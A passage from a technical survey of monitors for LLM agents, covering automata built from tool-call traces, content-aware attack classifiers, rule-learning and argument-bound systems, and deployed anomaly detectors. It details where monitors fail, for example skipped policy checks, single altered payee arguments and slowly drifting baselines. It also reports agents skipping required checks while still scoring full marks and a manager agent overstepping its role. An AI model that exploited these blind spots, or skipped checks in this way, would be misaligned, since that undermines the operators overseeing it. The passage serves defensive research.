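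Averaging makes a single odd step hard to detect in a long run, as it does with embeddings. If every other step contributes 0.3 bits, one unseen step gives a four-step run a score of 1.9 but a 40-step run only 0.46. Cho and colleagues therefore also record the highest surprise of any step.

Smoothing creates another problem in states that the agent rarely visits. After five visits to a state, an unseen step has probability 1/15 and a surprise of 3.9 bits. A legitimate step that occurred once in 100 visits to another state has a surprise of 5.8 bits, so it looks more suspicious than the unseen step. Operators should check how many visits each score is based on before they compare scores across states.

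On SWE-agent, looking only one step back loses some information about the next activity but keeps most of what three steps provide. The average uncertainty was 2.16 bits with no context, 1.06 given the previous activity, 0.80 given the previous two and 0.79 given the previous three. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses the same regularity to generate tool sequences for benchmarks, on the grounds that whether a tool is plausible often depends on the few before it. But a rule such as "check the policy before any refund" may connect calls many steps apart, and good average prediction doesn't show that a model has captured it.

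### Altered traces

The automata had 7 to 43 states, and their average fitness on held-out runs was at least 0.997 on all twelve datasets. On the datasets where Cho and colleagues tested altered traces, the automata rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs. Cho and colleagues then made one small change at a time, and the table shows the percentage of these altered runs that the automata rejected.

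| Dataset | Substitution | Insertion | Swap of neighbours | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 81 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 87 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| WebArena (websites) | 100 | 96 | 100 | 84 |
| AgentNet (desktop) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| tau2-bench airline | 78 | 90 | 93 | 77 |
| tau2-bench retail | 79 | 92 | 95 | 80 |
| tau2-bench telecom | 77 | 96 | 93 | 61 |

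A run is rejected if any of its steps has no transition, which is a strict rule for long traces. SWE-agent runs average 87 steps, so an average fitness of 0.999 could mean that nearly one in ten unaltered runs contains an unseen step. Flagging every such run would cause many false alarms.

Some of the alterations also could not happen in practice. Cho and colleagues give the example of swapping a customer's message with a tool call. The automaton rejects this swap because the customer has to reply before the agent continues, but the program that runs the agent already enforces that order. Swaps may have high rejection rates partly because some of them break this order.

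When two tool calls can be swapped, the swap may be harmless. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes an agent that helps a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, and that can consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. An automaton built from traces that contain only one of these orders will reject the other.

Cho and colleagues also ran three standard process-mining algorithms on the traces. Precision ranged from 0.00 to 0.80, averaging 0.25 for the inductive miner and 0.45 for the heuristic miner. The algorithms with the best fitness tended to produce flower models, which permit almost any order. These figures are not directly comparable with the rejection rates above, because precision measures the share of a model's allowed behavior that occurs in the log. The highest value, 0.80 on the telecom data, may also come from coarser labels. One miner's model of that dataset has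 only 4 transitions, although the agents had 42 activities.

### Skipped checks

The automata were worst at detecting deletions, the alteration closest to a skipped check, with rejection rates of 61% to 98%. Cho and colleagues say the rates were low on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, because shorter traces are more likely to remain valid beginnings of a run.

Even 61% may be too optimistic for a real skipped check. The test deleted one activity at a time, but an agent that skips a check leaves out both the call and its response. In the tau2-bench traces, the responses of different tools share one label. If *r* stands for a response, the normal refund run and the run without a policy check are:

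- L, *r*, C, *r*, R, *r*, E, *r*
- L, *r*, R, *r*, E, *r*

The shorter run has a fitness of 1 because every pair in it also occurs in the normal run. A run that issues the refund before the policy check also has a fitness of 1. A designer can avoid this by leaving responses out of the sequence or by labelling each one with its tool, so that R directly after "response to L" would be a new pair.

The reference set may also contain many runs in which the agent skipped checks, since agents often reach the right result without them. *CXBench* (2026) describes an insurance task in which gpt-5.4-mini submitted the correct claim review without checking that the person reporting the claim was authorized to do so. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an airline run on tau2-bench that received full marks although the agent never verified that its changes had taken effect.

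*PolicyGuide* (2026) measured how common such runs are on the telecom tasks, where the automaton was weakest at detecting deletions. Two of its authors used the policy and the support manual to list the required steps, including identification, consent and a final verification. A standard agent completed the task and passed every check in 17.5% of 160 runs. The rest include runs that failed the task as well as runs that skipped steps.

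The surprise score can then favor the wrong run. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, reduced 347 runs of his own agent product to sequences of four letters, for exploring, executing, planning and verifying. After an execution step, the next step was another execution 68.0% of the time and a verification 2.1% of the time. Without smoothing, these transitions have surprises of 0.6 and 5.6 bits, so an agent that verifies its work gets a much higher surprise score than one that doesn't.

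Verification directly followed execution in 20 of Deng's runs, and all 20 succeeded. At the overall success rate of 92.5%, 20 runs would all succeed by chance about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that verification helped. His findings still show why a required check needs an explicit rule.

### Other states and labels

Alergia could help with the response problem because it keeps the response after a lookup separate from the response after a policy check if different calls tend to follow them. A refund straight after the lookup would then be unfamiliar again. However, Alergia can produce more states, with fewer observations each. On the telecom data, it needed 75 states, compared with 43 for the last-activity method. When Cho and colleagues used each automaton's states to predict failure, Alergia's did worse on eight of nine datasets, but the researchers didn't compare the two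 methods on skipped calls.

Agents that act mostly through a general tool, such as a command line, need a different set of labels. Cho and colleagues grouped 175 raw SWE-agent commands and other messages into seven categories, such as searching and editing. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to create the categories. The model proposes labels for actions and their results, merges labels with similar meanings, and then assigns a pair of labels to every step. The Alergia algorithm learns an automaton from the resulting sequences of label pairs.

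In the paper's example, an agent tries to gain full control of a Linux computer. The command `sudo -l` lists what the current user may run with administrator rights, and the language model labels the command's output `EXPLOITABLE_SUDO`. This label records what the command found, which the command's name alone does not. Similarly, a policy check could be recorded as one activity when it returns "eligible" and another when it returns "not eligible". A refund after a "not eligible" result would then be unfamiliar.

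Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use their automata to explain behavior and guide weaker models, but they don't test the automata as novelty detectors. They learned each automaton from only 20 runs, so it would not be unusual for one to miss a path that fewer than about 14% of runs take. A detector would also need the language model to label the same behavior the same way every time, because inconsistent labels would make familiar behavior look new.

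### Unfamiliar traces and failed tasks

The automata separated traces from different datasets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 for every pair of datasets. Replaying one dataset's runs through another's automaton gave fitness between 0.00 and 0.51. This test is easy because a shopping agent and a coding agent use mostly different tools. When Cho and colleagues instead replaced 10% of the activities with random ones from the same dataset, the AUROC was still at least 0.917, although that means changing about nine steps in an 87-step coding run.

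Fitness alone predicted task failure with an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing. Failed runs mostly consist of familiar transitions. On tau2-bench, automata built separately from successful and failed runs had the same structure and differed only in how often the agents took each transition.

Prediction was much better when Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on runs labeled as successful or failed. The classifier used the surprise scores and features of each state, such as how often the agent visited it. Its AUROC on held-out runs ranged from 0.703 on SWE-smith to 0.941 on the telecom tasks. It was 0.894 on ATBench, a safety benchmark also used in experiments on tool arguments.

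The features behind these scores include message lengths and error rates as well as tool names and order. The table shows what each kind of information contributes on the two coding datasets. All rows use the same simple type of classifier, and the figures are AUROCs on held-out runs.

| Features | SWE-agent | SWE-smith |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity counts | 0.694 | 0.708 |
| Directly-follows pairs | 0.698 | 0.708 |
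| Length, variety and repetition | 0.782 | 0.690 |
| All of the above | 0.793 | 0.703 |
| Features of each state | 0.813 | 0.718 |

Pairs were hardly better than counts, which agrees with the findings on software logs. Adding the features of each state improved on the best simpler set by only 0.01 to 0.02, and some of that gain may come from message lengths and errors.

Cho and colleagues also prove that surprise can be an optimal test for failure if each activity depends only on the current state. But the proof is about the difference between two scores, one from a model of failed runs and one from a model of successful runs. A one-class detector has no model of failed runs, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

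The result closest to a one-class detector's comes from a score that uses no trained classifier. It combines unseen transitions, unusual final states, repetition, length and time spent in each state. Its AUROC was 0.747 on SWE-agent and 0.653 on SWE-smith, compared with 0.563 and 0.406 for unseen transitions alone.

They also simulated a monitor that stops SWE-agent runs early if the agent repeats itself too much or visits too few states. The monitor stopped runs after 32% of their steps on average, with a precision of 85.9% (the share of stopped runs that would have failed) and a recall of 95.5%. Its F1 was 0.904, but 84.3% of all runs failed, so stopping every run would have scored 0.914.

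The same figures imply that the monitor stopped about 84% of the runs that would have succeeded. With a much stricter threshold on repetition, it stopped no successful runs and caught 11.3% of the failures. This setting may be worthwhile when long runs are expensive. On the retail tasks, the monitor's precision was 31.0%, slightly worse than picking runs at random.

### Changing the model

Cho and colleagues offer some evidence that an operator can keep the old reference set after replacing the agent's language model. Four models from the first half of 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) attempted the same tau2-bench tasks. One automaton built from all four models' traces fitted each model's held-out runs with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues conclude that, on these tasks, the tools and the program around the model shape the structure of a run more than the model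 does.

But the pooled automaton was built from runs of all four models, whereas an operator who switches to a new model has only the old model's runs. Cho and colleagues tested this situation by building the automaton from one model's runs and replaying another's. Average fitness was 0.962 on the airline tasks, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom. At typical run lengths, that is between about half and one unfamiliar step per run. A detector that flagged every unseen transition could send a large share of the new model's normal runs to a reviewer.

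Classifiers trained to predict failure on one model's runs also did worse on another model's runs. The average AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.786, with a low of 0.54 for the worst pair of models.

Other studies find that an agent's actions can reveal which model controls it. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) trained a classifier to identify the model controlling a web browser, and it was right roughly ten times as often as chance. The timing of actions was the most useful feature, but when trained on runs with added delays, the classifier relied on features such as where the agent clicked. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) uses the choice and order of actions to help identify the model behind a coding agent. It notes that two agents can write the same correct fix while inspecting, testing and recovering from errors differently.

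These findings are compatible with a shared automaton, because two models can use the same transitions at very different rates. The refund shop could therefore keep the old automaton as a draft of the allowed transitions, but it should collect new runs to re-estimate the probabilities and reset the threshold.

When an agent's model is replaced, a separate test should also show whether the new model performs the required checks. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang and Hsu, 2026) reports 5,760 compliance tests on three models in 12 regulated fields, with the agent's instructions and memory kept the same. Some changes of model altered the agent's decisions significantly and others didn't. Every model claimed to comply fully with the policy, so asking the new model whether it complied would not have revealed the difference.

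## Experiments on arguments, tool responses and data flow

Variant 3 of the refund run, the 4,000-dollar payment to a new account, differs from a normal run only in the arguments of one call. A few recent experiments tested whether detectors can find such differences.

### The same runs with and without their content

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on two descriptions of each run, one with the text of arguments and responses and one without. The main data came from RAS-Eval, the security benchmark on which Advani could measure recall but not false alarms. Zavrak used 605 normal runs as well as 3,797 in which an adversary had altered tool-call arguments, responses, or both. The runs covered 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches.

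The software turns each run into a session graph, in which every tool call is a node. An order edge joins each call to the next. A data-flow edge joins two calls if text from the earlier call's response reappears in the later call's arguments. In the refund run, a data-flow edge would join the order lookup to the refund if the order number appears in both the lookup's response and the refund's arguments.

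Each node then gets one of two sets of features:

- The metadata features are the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments.
- The content features are two embeddings of 384 numbers each, one for the arguments and one for the response. The software embeds only the first 512 characters of each text.

The hash is a number between 0 and 1. Identical arguments always get the same number, while different arguments, even "Alice" and "alice", get practically unrelated ones. The metadata can therefore show that exactly the same arguments have occurred before, but not what they were or how similar two different ones are.

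GraphSAGE, a graph network, combines each call's features with those of its neighbours in two rounds, then takes the average and maximum over all calls. A small classifier turns the result into a verdict. To find out how much the graph contributes, Zavrak also gave several classifiers the average and maximum of the content features without any edges. The table shows the results on tasks absent from the training data.

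| Features | Classifier | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | Graph network | 0.640 |
| Content | Graph network | 0.917 |
| Content, no graph | Small neural network | 0.896 |
| Content, no graph | Logistic regression | 0.917 |
| Content, no graph | Boosted decision trees | 0.975 |

Adding content made much more difference than adding a graph. Zavrak explains that most attacks in this benchmark change what the calls contain, not which tools are called. The 0.640 is less certain than the other figures because it varied by about 0.11 across three random splits, and because one table lists it under GraphSAGE and another under a different graph network. The trees, which did best, were given only content, so the best possible result on metadata may be somewhat higher.

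The boosted trees caught 92.7% of attacked runs and flagged 7.1% of normal ones at their default threshold. If one run in a thousand were attacked, reviewers would have to read about 77 normal runs for each attacked one they found.

### Runs of the same task in training and test data

The split between training and test runs mattered almost as much as the features. Researchers often assign runs at random, so runs of the same task end up in both sets and a classifier can score well by memorising tasks.

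Suppose attackers tampered with 95 of 100 runs of a file task but only 50 of 100 runs of a calendar task. A classifier that uses only the tools to recognise the task rates every file run as more suspicious than every calendar run. Its AUROC is 0.78, but it has learned nothing about tampering and would do no better than guessing on a new task.

A task-disjoint split prevents this by putting all runs of a task in the same subset. Zavrak assigned 70% of the tasks to training, 10% to validation and 20% (16 tasks) to testing. The table compares this split with a random one, using a graph network called GAT.

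| Features | Random split | Task-disjoint split | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

Metadata loses most of its apparent value on new tasks, although it seems to work nearly as well as content with a random split. Content features lose less, but they also perform better on familiar tasks.

The right split depends on whether the detector will encounter new tasks. A general assistant gets new tasks all the time, so the task-disjoint figures apply. The refund agent does the same task every day, so its detector may legitimately learn what normal runs of that task look like. The random-split figures are still too optimistic for it, because those classifiers also trained on attacked runs of the same tasks, and a shop that has just deployed its agent has no attacked runs to train on.

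### A single altered argument

Results differ greatly between types of attack, which the overall scores do not show. Zavrak reports the graph network's recall for each type on one of the three splits.

| What the attacker altered | Test runs | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments and responses | 527 | 0.869 |
| Responses only | 77 | 0.818 |
| Arguments only | 57 | 0.368 |

The network caught 21 of the 57 runs (37%) in which only the arguments had changed. With so few runs, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 50%, but it is clearly far below the recall for the other two types of attack. The overall results mostly reflect the easiest type, in which attackers altered both arguments and responses, because it made up about 82% of the attacked runs.

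Zavrak's explanation is that replacing one value, such as a file path, moves the embedding of the arguments so little that the change falls within normal variation. A changed amount or a missing "not" can be hard to detect for the same reason. Variant 3 of the refund run is a case of this type, since the shop's tools respond normally and only the refund's amount and payee are wrong. An operator concerned mainly with wrong payees will probably get a recall closer to 0.37 than to 0.87 from this representation, even with a classifier trained on thousands of attacks.

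### Labels and model identity

All of these classifiers are supervised, and one of Zavrak's experiments hints that a novelty score might not detect the signal they used. A graph network was pretrained on normal runs alone to produce similar vectors for two slightly altered copies of the same run, then trained on labelled examples. Pretraining should have helped most when labels were scarce, but with 10% of the labels the pretrained network reached an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.800 for the same network without pretraining. On metadata, the pretrained network scored 0.510 even with all the labels.

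In this dataset, the 10% is roughly 350 labelled runs, about 300 of them attacked, which is more than most operators could collect.

Eight models produced the normal runs, but all the attacked runs came from one model, glm-4-flash, so a classifier could score well by recognising that model. Zavrak tested this by training a classifier to tell from the metadata whether glm-4-flash had produced a run, using only normal runs. Its AUROC was 0.41, below chance, so the metadata do not seem to identify the model.

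This check covers only the features that worked badly, so it doesn't show whether the content features reveal which model produced a run. Models differ in how they phrase a search query or an email, and an embedding may capture that. The best test would use normal and attacked runs from glm-4-flash alone, but the benchmark has too few normal ones. The low recall on altered arguments is weak evidence that the network didn't rely mainly on the model's style. glm-4-flash wrote the calls in those runs too, so a network that did should have detected more of them.

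### What the data-flow edges record

The graph's small contribution might suggest that data flow is not worth representing. But Zavrak's edges record much less than where each argument came from. The software draws a data-flow edge if either of two conditions holds:

- The first 50 characters of the response appear in the later call's arguments.
- One of the first five words of the response appears there and has more than four characters.

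It skips responses longer than 1,000 characters, to avoid accidental matches.

Suppose the order lookup returns "order 551207 total 40 card 88120046". The refund call contains the order number 551207, so the software joins the two calls with an edge. In variant 3, the agent refunds the same order to a different account. The order number still matches, so the edge remains and the graph has the same shape as in a normal run. The card number is the sixth word of the response, so the rule doesn't cover it.

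A finer representation would record the source of every argument. In the normal refund, the amount and the card number both come from the lookup's response. In variant 3, the new account number comes from somewhere else, which may be the customer's message, which Zavrak's graph leaves out, or an instruction hidden in some other response. A detector could score the unusual source even if it had never seen that account number, and a new customer's card would not look suspicious as long as it came from the order.

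None of these experiments tested this finer version, so Zavrak's results are only weak evidence about it. It would also miss an attack that alters the lookup's response to contain the thief's account, because the payee would still come from the expected source and the run would look normal. A designer therefore has to decide which sources to trust.

### Two results on ATBench

Content features did worse than Cho and colleagues' automaton features on a second benchmark, ATBench, a set of 1,000 curated agent runs. About half of the runs are unsafe, including some with jailbreaks or malicious instructions in tool responses. Zavrak's best classifier had an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.894 for Cho and colleagues.

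| | Zavrak | Cho and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 999 | 1,000 |
| Distinct labels | 2,084 tools | 14 activities |
| Features | Embeddings of arguments and responses | Visits, message lengths, errors, timing and surprise for automaton states |
| Best classifier | Random forest | Boosted decision trees |
| Training, validation and test shares | 70%, 10%, 20% | 80% and 20%, no validation set |
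| AUROC | 0.784 | 0.894 |

The 14 activities can't be the names of 2,084 tools, so most of them must be broader categories, such as a message's sender and content type. The 0.894 is therefore not a result about tool names, and it doesn't show that the order of tool calls is more informative about safety than their content.

Different data probably don't explain the gap. The two datasets have the same name and nearly the same size, and Zavrak dropped only one run, which had no tool calls, so they are likely the same version. An unusually easy test set doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the automaton features still averaged 0.864 when Cho and colleagues repeated the test on other splits of the data. Neither study could use a task-disjoint split, because the runs in ATBench don't share tasks.

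Message length is a more plausible explanation. The automaton features include the lengths of messages throughout the run, whereas Zavrak's features cover only tool calls and their responses. A jailbreak is part of the user's message, so if jailbreaks are longer than ordinary requests, a detector could identify them by length alone. Cho and colleagues also remark that ATBench's activities are only weakly related to its safety labels, which suggests that much of the result came from something other than the sequence of activities. Running both sets of features on one split, with message lengths removed, would show whether this explanation is right.

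ATBench was hard for content features partly because its runs are short, with a median of two or three tool calls, and some of its attacks are subtle. When Zavrak pooled ATBench with RAS-Eval and added 832 normal runs from a third collection, the AUROC rose to 0.986. But the third collection contained no attacks, so a classifier could have labelled all 832 runs correctly just by recognising their format.

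### Rules learned from normal runs

The system in *TraceAegis* is closer to novelty detection because it builds its model only from normal runs. It reads the logs of a gateway program that all of the agent's tool calls pass through, so it needs no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

The software first arranges the tools in levels. It places each tool at the earliest position where that tool occurs in any normal run, then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across runs. In a simulated clinic, the agent gets a list of symptom keywords (level 1), asks which departments to recommend (level 2), and fetches a checklist from each department (level 3). If a patient needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, the software splits the run into two units, one ending in each department, so the order in which the agent contacted the departments no longer matters.

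A language model then writes a rule for each kind of unit. For example, if knee pain and arm pain led to orthopaedics in earlier runs, the rule lists both symptoms as reasons for choosing that department. In a new run, the system first flags any unfamiliar units, then uses the language model to check whether familiar units meet their rules' conditions. The second check can catch an agent sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry, even when every tool call is in a familiar order.

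The researchers tested the system on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs contained unfamiliar, malicious sequences, and the other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content. The table gives F1 scores for two of the five language models tested, with and without the learned units and rules.

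| Agent | Language model | Model alone | With units and rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.648 | 0.936 |

The gain was largest for purchase requests with familiar sequences but wrong content. GPT-OSS-120B found 13 of these 150 runs without the rules and 130 with them. A smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, found only 64 with the rules, so the method depends on a capable model. Judging by precision and recall, the best configurations flagged about 3% of normal runs in the clinic and 6% in purchasing.

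Dividing runs into units mattered more than the rules. In the clinic, removing the rules lowered GPT-OSS-120B's F1 from 0.948 to 0.892, while removing the units lowered it to 0.499. Without units, the language model had to summarise whole runs that mixed several departments, and its rules were muddled and incomplete.

However, splitting runs into units can hide a skipped step. Suppose the refund agent's reference set contains both orders of the lookup and the policy check. The two tools then share a level, and the normal run splits into L, R, E and C, R, E. Variant 2, the harmless reordering, gives the same two units and passes. Variant 4, which skips the policy check, gives only L, R, E, which is also familiar. The structure check would miss the omission, and the rules would not flag the missing unit because they apply only to units that are present.

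The comparison with the rules is also lenient. The language model is instructed to accept a call's conditions if at least one resembles a condition in the rule, and to ignore extra or missing ones. This allows for differences in how patients describe their symptoms, but it could also accept a refund with the right order number and the wrong payee.

The researchers also tried the system on an agent that looks for security flaws in software at a technology company. The company's testers created 140 runs with abnormal sequences, and the system detected 132 of them. In one run, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this test.

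### Bounds on each argument

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents Praetor, a system that combines an automaton with explicit limits on arguments and blocks any tool call that departs from past normal runs. Each state in the automaton represents a tool and up to three calls before it, so a refund after a lookup and a policy check is a different state from a refund straight after a lookup.

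Every transition also has limits for the arguments of the next call, and these depend on the type of argument:

- For a number, the software accepts the range seen in normal runs, widened by 5% of the limit at each end. If past refunds were between 5 and 200 dollars, it accepts 4.75 to 210 dollars and blocks 4,000.
- For free text, it accepts a value whose embedding is about as close to the average of past values as those values were.
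- For a category, it accepts only values that occurred in normal runs.
- For sensitive arguments, such as file paths, it also requires an exact match, even though they are text.

Dang tested Praetor on simulated agents from a security benchmark. Without protection, 79.0% of attacks succeeded on three agents with structured workflows (customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration). Praetor reduced this to 2.2%, compared with 12.8% for Aegis, an existing filter that does not track the order of calls within a session. With Praetor, attacks succeeded more often on two agents with more open-ended work (8.6% for travel planning and 12.6% for research), because these agents' normal runs vary more and the automaton has to permit more variation.

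Praetor caused 2.0% of legitimate tasks to fail. Dang built the customer-service automaton from 400 normal runs and kept 100 to test for false alarms. If the 2.0% represents two failures in those 100 runs, it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. An operator can review and approve a blocked call, which the next scheduled update adds to the automaton.

Choosing how many earlier calls to include in each state involves the same compromise as choosing the size of an alphabet. In a set of attacks that began with three normal calls, every attack succeeded when states included one earlier call, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. The share of legitimate tasks that failed rose to 3.2% with four earlier calls and 7.1% with five, because the states became too specific. The best number probably depends on the agent, and here it may also reflect how Dang constructed the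 attacks.

Some of the protection came from knowing which tools the agent uses. In the customer-service workflow, 42% of attempts to extract data over several steps failed because the last tool never occurred in normal runs, so a list of permitted tools would have stopped them. The other 58% used a tool seen in normal runs, but at the wrong point. For the agent that ran operating-system tasks, which had 45 tools, the shares were 15% and 85%.

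Limits on arguments matter when an attack uses a permitted sequence of tools. Dang generated 1,000 artificial attacks by attaching harmful endings to normal beginnings, and 14 of them matched a permitted sequence. The argument checks stopped all 14, which is encouraging, but 14 attacks are too few to show how reliable the checks are. Limits based on similarity of meaning are the weakest part, because harmful text can resemble normal text. Dang therefore concludes that the defence ultimately depends on exact matching of sensitive arguments.

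Exact matching against past values suits arguments that take few values, such as the folders an agent may read or the internal addresses it may write to. The refund agent's payee differs for almost every customer, so the software has to compare it with the card that `lookup_order` returned in the same run. If an attacker might have altered that response, the software has to compare the payee with the shop's database instead, as Agent-C does.

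## Case studies and deployed monitors

Most experiments on representations use runs already labelled as normal or bad, but an operator starts with an unlabelled log. Two case studies applied process mining to such logs. In both, deviations were easy to find, but establishing which ones mattered was harder.

### A coffee shop run by four agents

In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) built a simulated coffee shop in which four GPT-4.1 agents take orders, manage stock, prepare drinks and handle refunds. In a workshop, 18 practitioners, including consultants and enterprise architects, interacted with the agents for an hour and produced 371 cases, some with deliberately induced failures such as hallucinations and loops.

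The log contains an event for each user message, language model call, tool call and handover between agents. Process-mining software turned these events into a workflow graph, which shows each directly-follows pair and its count. The order agent called `process_order` 348 times, and handed over to the inventory agent 191 times and to the customer-service agent 66 times. The inventory agent called `check_inventory` 249 times and handed over to the barista agent 180 times. The graph shows the usual sequence of steps from order to drink, but not what anyone ordered or paid.

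Vu and colleagues then compared cases with the specified workflow. In one case, the order agent omitted `calculate_total`. In another, the barista agent skipped `estimate_prep_time` and later called `remake_order_item`, which the workflow did not include at that point. They also found two variants among 17 similar orders. The barista agent estimated the preparation time before making the drink in 13 orders but not in the other 4. Both variants ended with a completed order.

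Whether these deviations mattered depends on facts that the sequence of calls doesn't contain:

| Deviation | Consequential if | Harmless if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No `calculate_total` | the customer paid the wrong amount | `process_order` works out the price itself |
| No `estimate_prep_time` | the shop owes refunds for late drinks | nobody uses the estimate |
| Extra `remake_order_item` | the first drink was fine | the first drink was wrong |

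Vu and colleagues could not tell which of these applied, because they did not objectively measure task accuracy or decision quality. They also don't say which of these deviations they had induced. An alignment that penalises all deviations equally wouldn't help distinguish the two omissions. An analyst at a real shop could compare each payment with the menu prices and check whether customers who got no estimate complained more often.

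A novelty score would not have helped with the two variants either. The barista agent skipped the estimate in 4 of 17 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 47%. Even 10% is too common for a detector that flags only the rarest runs.

Two features of the log could also mislead a reviewer. It includes an agent's reasoning only if the model returns it, so it may show that an agent deviated but not why. It treats each conversation as one case, so if a customer orders a latte and then asks about a refund for yesterday's tea, the software combines the two requests into one run that fits neither workflow.

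When asked which insights were most valuable, 78% of the practitioners chose the variants and 44% chose compliance. The study didn't test whether they could use the dashboard to pick out a harmful run.

### Intended and accidental variation

Fournier and colleagues tried to explain deviations by examining the agents' specification (the code and instructions that define them). In the 290 runs of their calculator on the sum 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, they labelled each event with both the agent and the tool. These labels revealed the manager agent's breach of its role. With tool names alone, an addition by the manager would have looked the same as one by the calculator agent.

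Fournier and colleagues combined process discovery with causal discovery, which uses the times of the calls to infer which ones depend on others. Both methods show points where runs split into different paths. The researchers call a split a decision point if the specification requires it, and a variation point if it comes from the language model's randomness. To tell the two apart, they describe the split as a rule in words, then ask a language model to find a matching statement in the specification.

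Fournier and colleagues demonstrated this on one split, in which the calculator agent did the division and then either it or the manager did the addition. Llama 3.3 70B labeled the split a decision point, citing an instruction to divide before adding as implying the rule. But as the researchers point out, the instruction explains only why addition came next, not why the agent doing it varied. An operator who relied on the model's answer alone would have classed an accident as intended behavior. One example is not enough to estimate the method's error rate.

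The repair also took two attempts. The researchers first gave the manager an empty tool list, but it still called some tools. It stopped only after they also rewrote its instructions and the task description.

Finding rare branches takes a lot of data, because many runs never reach a given split. Only 122 of the 290 runs reached this one. To be 95% sure of seeing a branch that 1% of those runs take, Fournier and colleagues would have needed about 418 runs beyond the original 290.

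An accidental deviation from the specification may not affect the result. The manager agent violated the specification by adding numbers itself, but the answer was the same as if another agent had added them. A specification can also permit something harmful, such as refunds with no upper limit. Comparing the log with the specification can remove intended variation from the review queue, but someone still has to judge the effects of the remaining deviations.

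### What deployed monitors read

Companies and open-source developers have released several monitors for agents. Their documentation usually describes the input in some detail but seldom includes error rates.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* lists reasoning traces, tool interactions and execution flows as inputs. The service reads OpenTelemetry logs separately from the running agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down but also can't block actions such as payments. In the first of its three layers, fast statistical detectors select unusual sessions. A slower analysis then judges each selected session and explains the result, and a third layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters. To use the service, operators must request access and record the content of prompts and responses.

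This design saves money, but later layers can find only the bad runs that the first layer selects. If the first layer selects 80% of the bad runs and the second recognises 90% of those, overall recall is 72%.

*BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) describes a platform that compares the tools in an agent's plan with those it used, and lists any that were unplanned or missing. For a refund agent that planned the usual four calls, the platform would report the skipped check in variant 4 and the help page in variant 5, but not the wrong payee in variant 3. A second check examines one kind of argument, web addresses. It marks a site as an imposter if its name is within two character changes of a trusted one, as `examp1e.com` is of `example.com`.

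OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions, not just single actions, and can pause the session for the user to inspect.

*agentnorm*, a small open-source Python library, keeps five scores separate so that an alarm shows what was unusual:

- The volume score measures how much data the tools returned.
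- The sequence score measures how unusual the order of calls was.
- The scope score checks whether the agent touched data belonging to someone other than the customer it was serving.
- The new-tool score reports tools that the agent has never used before.
- The rate score measures the number of calls per run.

None of these scores directly uses a refund's amount or payee. The scope score could cover the payee, but only if the developer writes a function that looks up who owns the account.

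Operators set a limit on the share of normal runs that the library may flag, and the library divides it among the five scores. The documentation reports a test with a limit of 1% on 2,400 synthetic runs, in which the developers planted one anomaly at a time:

| Planted anomaly | Runs flagged |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.7% |
| A tool the agent has never used | 100% |
| Data belonging to another customer | 100% |
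| Three extra ordinary calls | 98.7% |
| One result 100 times its usual size | 69.3% |
| One result 10 times its usual size | 4.8% |

According to the documentation, these figures are upper bounds for an adversary who adapts, because the developers made up both the runs and the anomalies. Tests on real traffic cover only one deployment and tens of runs, but they showed that an early version flagged every normal run of an agent it had not seen before, since all of that agent's tools were new to it. The developers fixed this by pooling some scores across agents and switching others off until enough history exists. As a result, for a new agent version, the library caught none of 1,000 runs with planted bursts or extra calls.

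AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises operators to spend two to four weeks recording totals across many runs, such as how often an agent selects each tool and how often it escalates to a person. These figures are suited to detecting gradual changes, such as those after a model update, but a single refund to the wrong account would hardly affect them.

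AWS also recommends updating this baseline regularly, because a fixed one will eventually flag every day as abnormal. But a rolling baseline can absorb a slow decline. If the share of refunds without a policy check rises by one percentage point a week, each week looks much like the last, and after 20 weeks a fifth of refunds skip the check.

Checking a monitor's flag rate continually can cause false alarms. In simulations for *agentnorm*, an ordinary statistical test repeated after every run raised a false alarm in 35% of streams of 10,000 runs, although the true rate never changed. A test designed for continual checking raised one in 3%, but it was slow to detect real changes. When the flag rate doubled from 1% to 2% after 1,000 runs, the median delay before an alarm was 1,460 runs.

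Of these five sources, only *agentnorm* publishes error rates for its detector.

### The number of runs to review

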